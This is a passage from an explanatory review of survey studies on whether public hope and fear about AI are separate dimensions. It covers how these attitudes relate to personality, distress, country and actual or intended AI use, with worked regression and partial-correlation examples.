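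In Schepman and Rodway's British results, the gender differences in hope and fear were almost the same size, but only the difference in hope was statistically significant. On a five-point scale, women scored 0.163 points lower than men with the same other traits on the positive subscale (p = 0.020) and 0.150 points lower on the negative subscale (p = 0.072). The researchers reverse-scored the negative subscale, so a lower score means more fear. Looking only at the p-values would give the misleading impression that gender predicts hope but not fear.

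### Personality and trust

Schepman and Rodway designed this study to find out which psychological traits go with attitudes to AI. Participants answered 30 questions on the "Big Five" personality traits, 13 on distrust of corporations ("Corporations are driven by greed") and six on trust in people generally ("Most people are trustworthy"). The researchers then used regression, which estimates how each trait relates to an attitude score among people who are alike on the other traits.

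The table gives nine of the 11 traits tested. A coefficient of 0.16 means people one standard deviation higher on the trait score 0.16 standard deviations higher on the subscale. If both subscales measure a single dimension, the two coefficients in each row should be about equal, since the subscales are almost equally reliable.

| Trait | Hope | Lack of fear | Significant for | Difference, in standard errors |
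|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.33 | −0.14 | Both | 3.1 |
| Being a woman | −0.14 | −0.11 | Hope only | 0.5 |
| Computer expertise | 0.17 | 0.15 | Both | 0.3 |
| Extraversion | −0.22 | −0.21 | Both | 0.2 |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | 0.13 | Lack of fear only | 2.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | 0.18 | Lack of fear only | 2.1 |
| Negative emotionality | −0.10 | 0.04 | Neither | 1.9 |
| Distrust of corporations | −0.16 | −0.32 | Both | 2.5 |
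| Trust in people | 0.16 | 0.07 | Hope only | 1.5 |

Schepman and Rodway did not compare the coefficients directly, so the last column is an estimate from their published figures. Both coefficients in a row come from the same people, so chance tends to push them in the same direction, and their difference is more precise than it would be with two separate samples. How much more precise depends on how closely hope and lack of fear are correlated among people with the same traits. The two subscales correlated at 0.48 overall, and the estimate assumes 0.4 after accounting for the traits.

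Significance tests are a poor guide to whether a trait relates differently to hope and fear. Trust in people was significant only for hope, and Schepman and Rodway suggest that people may credit AI's benefits partly to individuals and blame its harms on corporations. But the two coefficients for trust in people differ by only 1.5 standard errors, so the apparent contrast could be chance. Distrust of corporations was significant for both subscales, and they write that it applied equally to both. But it was about twice as strongly related to fear as to hope, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance.

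For four of the 11 traits, the relationships with hope and with lack of fear differ by two standard errors or more. If every trait were equally related to both, we would expect a difference this large for about one trait in 20, and four out of 11 would be very unlikely. As a group, these results favour two dimensions, but age is the only trait for which the difference is secure on its own. The differences for agreeableness and conscientiousness barely reach two standard errors, and a slightly different assumption about the correlation would take agreeableness below that level.

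Wording could also explain some of the differences. An agreeable person may dislike endorsing harsh statements, such as that AI is "sinister", and so seem less fearful without having different beliefs about AI. This explanation fits distrust of corporations less well, because the items on organisations using AI unethically and AI spying on people resemble complaints about corporations. That overlap may be why distrust is more strongly related to fear.

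Extraversion and computer expertise fit the one-dimensional view. Introverts and people with more computer expertise were more hopeful and less fearful. Schepman and Rodway suggest that introverts like AI because it lets them get things done without dealing with other people.

They entered the traits in three blocks, which gives another view of the same data.

| Block | Variation explained in hope (%) | Variation explained in lack of fear (%) |
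|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education and computer expertise | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| Personality, added next | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Trust and distrust, added last | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Total | 24.1 | 22.3 |

The paper gives the second and third figures for hope as 0.45 and 0.52, but only 0.045 and 0.052 fit the total. Overall, the traits explain about the same amount of variation in each score. Basic facts about people account for most of the explained variation in hope, while personality and trust account for most of it in fear. The researchers entered the basic facts first, so any variation those facts shared with personality or trust was attributed to the basic facts. But the order was the same for both subscales, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

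### Psychological distress

In the AIAI study, participants who reported more depression, anxiety or stress over the past week tended to have both more positive and more negative attitudes toward AI. Depression correlated at 0.20 with positive attitudes and 0.17 with negative ones, anxiety at 0.29 and 0.12, and stress at 0.24 and 0.20. If hope and fear were opposite ends of a single scale, distress could not correlate positively with both.

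Older people were less distressed, which complicates these figures. Age correlated at −0.37 with anxiety, for example. A partial correlation estimates how two things are related among people who are equal on a third. For age and hope among equally anxious people, it is (−0.20 − 0.29 × −0.37) ÷ √((1 − 0.29²) × (1 − 0.37²)), or −0.10. The other adjusted figures below use the same calculation.

| | Hope | Fear |
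|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Age, among equally anxious people | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| Anxiety | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Anxiety, among people of the same age | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Among equally anxious people, the age differences in hope and fear were no longer symmetrical. Older adults were clearly more fearful than younger adults but only slightly less hopeful. Younger people were more anxious, and anxious people scored higher on both hope and fear, so before accounting for anxiety, the age difference looked larger for hope and smaller for fear. In the adjusted results, anxiety was linked about as strongly to hope as to fear.

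Krägeloh and colleagues suggest that distressed people may watch for anything that could affect them, good or bad, or may be more eager to form opinions about something uncertain. They also suggest that people with little distress may not have strong feelings about AI.

Acquiescence could also explain part of the pattern, because the distress questionnaire has no reversed items, but it would have to be strong to explain all of it. If it accounted for a sixth of the variation in each attitude score, it would have to account for about 30% of the variation in anxiety to produce the adjusted correlations in the table.

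### Countries

Views of AI differ more between countries than between most groups within them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research up to January 2025, found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. The 37-country survey that Lippert reported in September 2026 found a mix of concern and excitement about AI, and pessimism about its effect on jobs and economic inequality.

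These comparisons are weak evidence on whether hope and fear are separate, because questions like Pew's combine the two. People in different countries may also differ in how readily they agree with statements or choose the middle option. Dreksler and colleagues note that researchers don't use validated questionnaires enough, and that most of the research they reviewed comes from North America and Europe. Average GAAIS scores can't be compared directly across countries either, because the translations don't all have the same items.

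Their review suggests that understanding AI may raise both hope and fear. People who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but they can also be more concerned about certain risks. In the British GAAIS study, people with more computer expertise had more hope and less fear, so knowing about AI may have different effects from being good with computers. The results may also differ because the GAAIS asks mostly about AI in general, and an expert could be relaxed about AI as a whole but more worried than other people about a particular danger.

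## Do positive and negative beliefs predict who uses AI?

Americans are more concerned about AI than they were in 2021, yet more of them use it, which suggests that fear alone doesn't decide who uses AI. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew, and use had grown in every age group since August 2024. In Britain, 46% of workers and 77% of university students used AI at least a few times a month in April 2026, according to Educate Magazine's *Only 1 in 5 say education is preparing young people*.

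The British figures come from King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), for which the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over on 16–22 April 2026. The table shows their answers to five of the study's seven general statements about AI.

| Statement | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "I would rather avoid technologies that are based on AI" | 48 | 22 |
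| "I am afraid of AI" | 41 | 28 |
| "I will use AI in the future" | 43 | 26 |
| "AI will improve my life" | 27 | 38 |
| "AI is positive for humanity" | 24 | 39 |

Almost half (48%) would rather avoid AI, and 43% expect to use it. These may be different people, because the two figures add up to less than 100%. However, only 24% think AI is positive for humanity, so at least 19% expect to use it without holding that view. By the same reasoning, at least 16% expect to use it without agreeing that it will improve their own lives.

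Some of these people may think they will have no choice. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a separate survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026, in which 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. People who agree with "I will use AI in the future" may therefore expect to use it without wanting to.

### Hope, fear and use in different groups

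For the April study, Opinium also surveyed 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses. The table compares their answers with those of the general public and the 1,215 workers in the main sample.

| Group | Excited about new job opportunities from AI (%) | Worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28 | 69 |
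| Workers | 35 | 69 |
| People aged 16–29 | 46 | 69 |
| University students | 56 | 68 |
| Employers | 69 | 63 |

Excitement about AI varies by 41 points between groups, while worry varies by only 6. Students use AI far more than workers and are much more excited about it, but they are about as worried. We would expect this pattern if hope were more strongly related to use than fear is.

Employers most clearly hold both hopes and fears about AI. At least 32% of them must be both excited about new jobs and worried about the effect of job losses (69 + 63 − 100). Employers also decide whether many other people use AI at work.

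The public answered "don't know" more often than students did. Excluding those answers, 78% of the public and 71% of students are worried, so students are somewhat less fearful relative to the public than the raw figures suggest. Students also differ from the public in age and education, either of which could affect both their hopes and their use of AI. A better test compares individuals and considers their hopes and fears together.

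### Giving hope and fear separate weights

Suppose AI use correlates at 0.40 with hope and at −0.20 with fear, and hope and fear correlate at −0.30. Fearful people use AI less, but they are also less hopeful, which could explain part of the difference. Regression estimates how much fear predicts use among equally hopeful people, and how much hope predicts use among equally fearful people.

With two predictors and standardised scores, the weights follow from the three correlations:

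- Hope: (0.40 − (−0.20 × −0.30)) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) = 0.34 ÷ 0.91 = 0.37
- Fear: (−0.20 − (0.40 × −0.30)) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) = −0.08 ÷ 0.91 = −0.09

Among equally hopeful people, those whose fear is one standard deviation higher score just 0.09 standard deviations lower on use. Hope alone accounts for 16% of the variation in use, and adding fear raises that only to 16.7%.

Whether fear appears to predict AI use depends on the size of the study. A weight of −0.09 for fear would not be statistically significant in a study of 200 people (standard error about 0.07), but it would be significant in a study of 1,000 (standard error about 0.03).

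The weights also depend on how strongly hope and fear are correlated. In the next table, only that correlation changes, and AI use still correlates at 0.40 with hope and −0.20 with fear.

| Correlation between hope and fear | Weight of hope | Weight of fear |
|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | 0.51 | −0.35 |
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| −0.30 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| −0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| −0.70 | 0.51 | +0.16 |

When the correlation between hope and fear is −0.50, fear has zero weight, although fearful people in this example still use AI less. At −0.70, its weight is positive, meaning that among people with the same level of hope, the more fearful ones use AI slightly more. This is because fearful people in this example use AI more than their low hope would predict, and it doesn't mean that fear makes people use AI.

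Fear may also affect use more than its small weight suggests. Suppose Ruth reads about a chatbot leak and becomes afraid, which lowers her hopes for AI, so she stops using it. If everyone were like her, the full effect of fear would be the original −0.20, and the regression weight of −0.09 would leave out more than half of it. If hope instead reduced fear, −0.09 would be the right figure for fear's effect. Both possibilities are consistent with the regression.

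### Predicting intention and willingness

Most studies that compare the two beliefs measure intention or willingness to use AI, not actual use. Cicero et al. tested whether the Italian version of the GAAIS predicted intention in a second sample of 177 adults in the 2024–25 academic year. Participants rated the statement "My intention to start/continue using AI is high" from 1 to 7. The positive subscale predicted intention with a weight of 0.69 and accounted for 47% of its variation. The negative subscale had a weight of −0.20 and accounted for 4%.

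These weights come from two separate regressions, each with one subscale as its only predictor. In that case the standardised weight equals the correlation, so the weights do not measure what fear adds once hope is included. By the formula above, fear's weight in a joint regression would be zero if the subscales correlated at −0.29, and positive if the correlation were more strongly negative, as it was in most other GAAIS samples.

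The 0.69 probably exaggerates the effect of hope, since one of the positive items, "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job", is close to a statement of intention. Of the 177 participants, 122 already used AI at least several times a week, so the intention being measured was mostly to keep using it. Cicero et al. recorded how often people used AI, but tested the subscales only against intention.

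Three studies from 2026 each included positive and negative beliefs in the same model. In *Medical AI Use Intention Among Medical Students and Faculty*, Lee, Bang and Chae (2026) surveyed 141 students and 94 staff at a South Korean medical school in January and February 2026. They used one question to measure intention to use AI in education, clinical practice and research.

For *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* (September 2026), Na, Liu and Yan surveyed 441 Chinese consumers online, 73% of them women. They don't give the survey dates. Participants rated eight statements about their willingness to use each of two kinds of AI: chat AI, for conversation and companionship, and medical AI, such as diagnostic tools and surgical robots.

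The largest sample comes from *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026), which used face-to-face interviews with adults across China between October 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers asked how acceptable people found 11 applications, such as household robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual companions.

The table gives each belief's correlation with the outcome, then its weight in the joint model. The models also include other variables, such as AI literacy (how well people say they understand and can use AI).

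| Study and outcome | People | Hope: correlation | Hope: weight | Fear: correlation | Fear: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues, willingness to use chat AI | 441 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Na and colleagues, willingness to use medical AI | 441 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Lee and colleagues, students' intention | 141 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Lee and colleagues, staff's intention | 94 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
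| Ding and colleagues, acceptance of 11 applications | 6,617 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Hope is the better predictor in every row except the one for medical AI, where fear matters a great deal and hope hardly at all. Na and colleagues suggest that people weigh risks more heavily when their health is at stake. Another possible explanation is that their hope items asked about AI's benefits to society, such as "Artificial intelligence can benefit society". Someone can believe that and still not want an AI system to diagnose them. Participants also mostly agreed that AI does good, with an average of 5.9 out of 7 and little spread, so there was less variation in hope to use for prediction.

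In the medical row, fear's weight is nearly the same as its correlation because perceived benefit and perceived risk were barely correlated in this sample (0.08). Hope therefore doesn't hide part of fear's effect here, as it does in the example.

Among the Korean medical students, those who saw more risk were more inclined to use AI. Lee and colleagues treat this as exploratory, because the weight of 0.19 was not significant once they allowed for the uneven spread of answers. Their data were also poorly suited to showing whether fear predicts use. Only three questions measured risk, with a reliability (alpha) of 0.62, compared with six questions and an alpha of 0.88 for benefits. And 92% of participants agreed or strongly agreed that they intended to use AI, which left little reluctance for fear to explain.

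### Trust and perceived risk in China

The positive link between fear and acceptance in the Chinese survey is small but not due to chance, given the sample of 6,617. Ding and colleagues attribute it to "vigilant trust", in which people are both open to a technology and alert to its dangers. They measured four kinds of trust in automated technology. People with a generally trusting stance saw slightly more benefit in AI (a weight of 0.02) and more risk (0.07). People who thought automated systems well-intentioned saw more benefit (0.03) and much less risk (−0.20). The effect of trust on fear therefore depends on what people trust AI to do.

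They also suggest that people who expect the government to control AI may feel safe using it even if they consider it risky, but the survey did not test this.

AI literacy may also be part of the explanation. People who rated their own literacy higher saw more benefits (0.40) and more risks (0.17), and accepted AI more (0.28). But fear still had a small positive weight after Ding and colleagues accounted for literacy.

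Acquiescence could produce the same result. If it added a variance of 0.25 to true scores with a variance of 1, a true correlation of −0.11 between fear and acceptance would appear as (−0.11 + 0.25) ÷ 1.25, or 0.11, and a true correlation of 0.36 between hope and acceptance would appear as 0.49. Ding and colleagues found both of these correlations.

To check for problems of this kind, they extracted the largest single component from all the answers. It accounted for 21.5% of the variation, which they considered safely below the usual threshold of 50%. This is weak reassurance because acquiescence accounts for only 20% of each score in the example and would easily pass this test.

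Ding and colleagues also dropped 36% of their 10,294 valid interviews, mostly because people answered "do not know" to key questions, which leaves out people without clear opinions. Perceived risk was unrelated to acceptance of the least familiar products, so the positive link may apply only to products that people have heard a lot about.

### Predicting reported use

People's intention to use AI may not match their actual use. Gnambs, Stein and colleagues surveyed 1,098 German adults drawn at random from a panel recruited by phone. Their paper, *Attitudes, experiences, and usage intentions of artificial intelligence* (March 2025), doesn't give the survey dates. All the scores in the table run from 0 to 4, and the figures for work cover employed people only.

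| Area | Attitude to specific applications | Experience in the past 12 months | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.07 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| Health care | 2.50 | 0.69 | 1.77 |
| Education | 2.47 | 0.77 | 1.69 |

Attitudes were around or above the midpoint, but intention to use AI was below it and experience of using it was lower still. People also had the most experience of AI at work, the area where they liked it least. If attitudes decided use, people should have had the least experience of it there. A more likely explanation is that employers decide which tools their staff use. Gnambs and colleagues make the related point that company rules may stop workers from adopting AI even when they would like to.

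The researchers suggest other reasons for the gap between attitudes and use. People may not know which applications exist, or may not have used AI enough to run into its problems. They may also be ambivalent, since respondents' thoughts about AI were more favourable (2.81) than their feelings (2.33). The survey can't properly test for ambivalence because its attitude questionnaire, the ATTARI-WHE, does not measure fear.

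In a US survey, use of AI writing tools was related to both positive and negative beliefs about AI, but more strongly to positive ones. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 adults in May 2024 about their use of tools such as ChatGPT. The sample matched the population on age, gender, education, region and race, but was not random. On seven-point scales, people who had used these tools were 0.26 points less concerned about eight possible harms than similar people who had not. They were 0.53 points more positive about AI's likely impact on areas such as health care and jobs, and 0.86 points more supportive of developing it further.

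The contrast between 0.26 and 0.53 resembles the one between fear and hope in the studies of intention. But the impact scale ran from "definitely negative" to "definitely positive", so it measured a net judgment and not hope alone. Several of the eight harms, such as robots becoming conscious, have little to do with using ChatGPT to write a letter. Palm and colleagues also left age out of the published model, although younger adults use these tools more than older adults and had different levels of concern in 2024.

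*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found the same imbalance among college and university computing students. Those who used generative AI more were moderately more likely to have positive attitudes to it, and only slightly less likely to be sceptical or worried. These students use AI for programming, where they can see quickly whether it has helped.

Fear may have more influence on how people use AI than on whether they use it. In the June 2026 British survey, 42% said they deliberately limited their use, mostly because of privacy and security, including some who were positive about AI. Devlin and Stilgoe's *AI: the growing UK pushback* reports that in the same survey, members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than others both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. They saw more risks than benefits in AI. They were confident in their ability to use it, so lack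 of skill does not explain their caution.

A question about how often people use AI would count these young adults as frequent users but would not measure their restraint. If fear leads people to keep medical or financial details out of a chatbot they still use every day, fear will affect their behaviour but have almost no correlation with how often they use AI.

### Ambivalent users

The regressions above add up the effects of hope and fear, so they assume that fear has the same effect on hopeful people as on others. Ambivalence, which depends on the combination of the two, could have an effect that these models miss. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied ambivalence directly in *Exploring users' post-adoption use of generative AI*, a survey of 530 people who already used generative AI. Ambivalence was linked to both extended use and avoidance through users' trust and fear. The strength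 of its links to trust and fear depended on how transparent users thought the technology was.

This doesn't necessarily mean that ambivalent people both use AI more and avoid it more. If ambivalence lowered trust and raised fear, people would be more reluctant to use AI, so they would extend their use less and avoid it more. But one person could also do both. Ruth might use a chatbot more and more for her children's homework but refuse to discuss her mother's illness with it. Everyone in the sample already used generative AI, so the results apply to what people do after adopting it, not to whether they adopt it.

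### Which causes which?

Ruth may use AI because she expects it to help her children. She may instead expect that because a chatbot once explained fractions well. Or her employer's AI training may have made her both more hopeful and more likely to use AI at home. Any of these would produce a correlation between hope and use in a one-time survey.

Researchers often choose the direction of influence when they set up their models. Palm and colleagues treated use as an influence on attitudes, while Lee and colleagues treated beliefs as an influence on intention. Either choice can fit the same survey answers, because a correlation of 0.40 is the same whichever variable comes first. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which relates Americans' use of generative AI to their attitudes, notes that a one-off survey cannot show whether use shapes attitudes or attitudes predict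 adoption.

There is some general evidence that attitudes come before behaviour. Gnambs and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that found an average correlation of 0.52 between newly formed attitudes and behaviour. This figure may not apply to AI, because the meta-analysis covered attitudes to many things and most people's views of AI are no longer new.

**Skill as a common cause.** The survey by Na and colleagues allows a rough test of whether skill explains the link between hope and willingness. AI literacy correlated at 0.66 with perceived social benefit, 0.10 with perceived risk and 0.35 with willingness to use chat AI. Among people with equal literacy, the correlation between hope and willingness falls from 0.41 to 0.25. The correlation between fear and willingness strengthens from −0.18 to −0.23. (These are partial correlations, which are on a slightly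 different scale from the regression weights in the earlier table.)

Once AI literacy is held constant, hope and fear therefore predict willingness to use chat AI about equally well. But people may become more literate by using AI. If so, holding literacy constant also removes part of the effect of use, and the estimate of 0.25 is too low.

In *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them*, Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya (2026) sorted 526 people in the UK into two groups by their attitudes to, and dependence on, the language models behind chatbots. The more dependent group was also more accepting of the technology, more depressed and more anxious. Distress may lead people to seek comfort from a chatbot and to think well of it, or heavy use may add to their distress.

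Panel studies, which question the same people several times, help establish whether hope or use came first. Suppose hope and use correlate at 0.40 in spring, use in spring correlates at 0.65 with use in autumn, and hope in spring correlates at 0.35 with use in autumn. The last correlation arises partly because hopeful people were already using AI more in spring. Adjusting for spring use reduces the weight of hope to (0.35 − 0.65 × 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40²), or about 0.11. A cross-lagged analysis makes this calculation in both directions, to compare how well hope predicts later use with how well use predicts later hope.

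*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* applied this design to 372 medical students over three waves, but measured skill and critical thinking rather than hopes and fears. How much students took part in AI-assisted diagnosis was very stable, with weights of 0.64 and 0.68 from one wave to the next, which leaves little change for beliefs to explain. The design also cannot rule out a lasting common cause, such as a job that rewards both enthusiasm for AI and its use.

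In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) measured positive and negative attitudes repeatedly in 114 adults. The attitude scores in the table run from 1 to 5, and the scores for self-rated dependence on AI run from 5 to 20.

| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitudes | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
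| Dependence on AI | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |

Over the last year, people became less hopeful, less fearful and more dependent on AI. If hope were the main cause of dependence, dependence should have fallen too. AI may have become a habit that people no longer had strong views about. A general decline in willingness to agree with statements seems unlikely to explain the results, because dependence scores rose.

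These changes also provide rare evidence of how hope and fear move within individuals. Between August 2024 and August 2025, only 30% of participants became more positive and 18% became more negative. In Cacioppo and Berntson's reciprocal pattern, one score rises as the other falls, so at most 48% of participants (30 + 18) can have followed it, and the true share is probably lower. Some of the remaining changes will be random error, so this does not show that everyone else's hopes and fears really fell together.

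The study provides less evidence on whether beliefs affect use or use affects beliefs. In 2025, Suh and colleagues asked about more platforms and used a different scale, so the answers can't show how much each person's use changed. Their main finding was that people with stronger motives for using AI in August 2024, such as entertainment, company or escape, reported more problematic use a year later (a weight of 0.37), such as losing sleep because of AI or hiding how much they used it. They measured problematic use only in 2025, so some participants may already have had the problem when they described their motives.

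**Experiments.** Randomly assigning people to use AI rules out prior beliefs and common causes as explanations for differences between groups. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra et al., 2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which all 114 adults had taken part. Over five weeks in summer 2024, 89 people used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, for example to manage stress or talk through personal struggles. Another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. The assigned group became more attached to the chatbot and saw more empathy in it, but neither group became measurably more dependent.

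A year later, Suh and colleagues compared the attitudes of the 69 people from the first group and the 45 from the second who answered the follow-up. People who had used the assigned chatbot scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on positive attitudes and 0.12 higher on negative ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the standard error is about 0.19, so the true effect on positive attitudes could be from −0.2 to almost 0.6. The experiment rules out a very large lasting effect of five weeks' extra use but not a moderate one.

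It also compared extra AI use with ordinary use, rather than with no use. Both groups could use AI as much as they liked in the following year, which may have erased any difference between them.

A small field study of software developers suggests that using AI may change people's beliefs about it mainly when they first start. After a period of working with generative AI, 12 of 22 participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) said that using it had affected their view, and nine said it had not. Those nine said they already used it regularly and knew its strengths and weaknesses, or already found it helpful. The study had no comparison group, and asking people whether a study has changed their minds may encourage them to say yes. If first experiences do matter most, experiments on people who already use AI will find little change in their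 hopes or fears.
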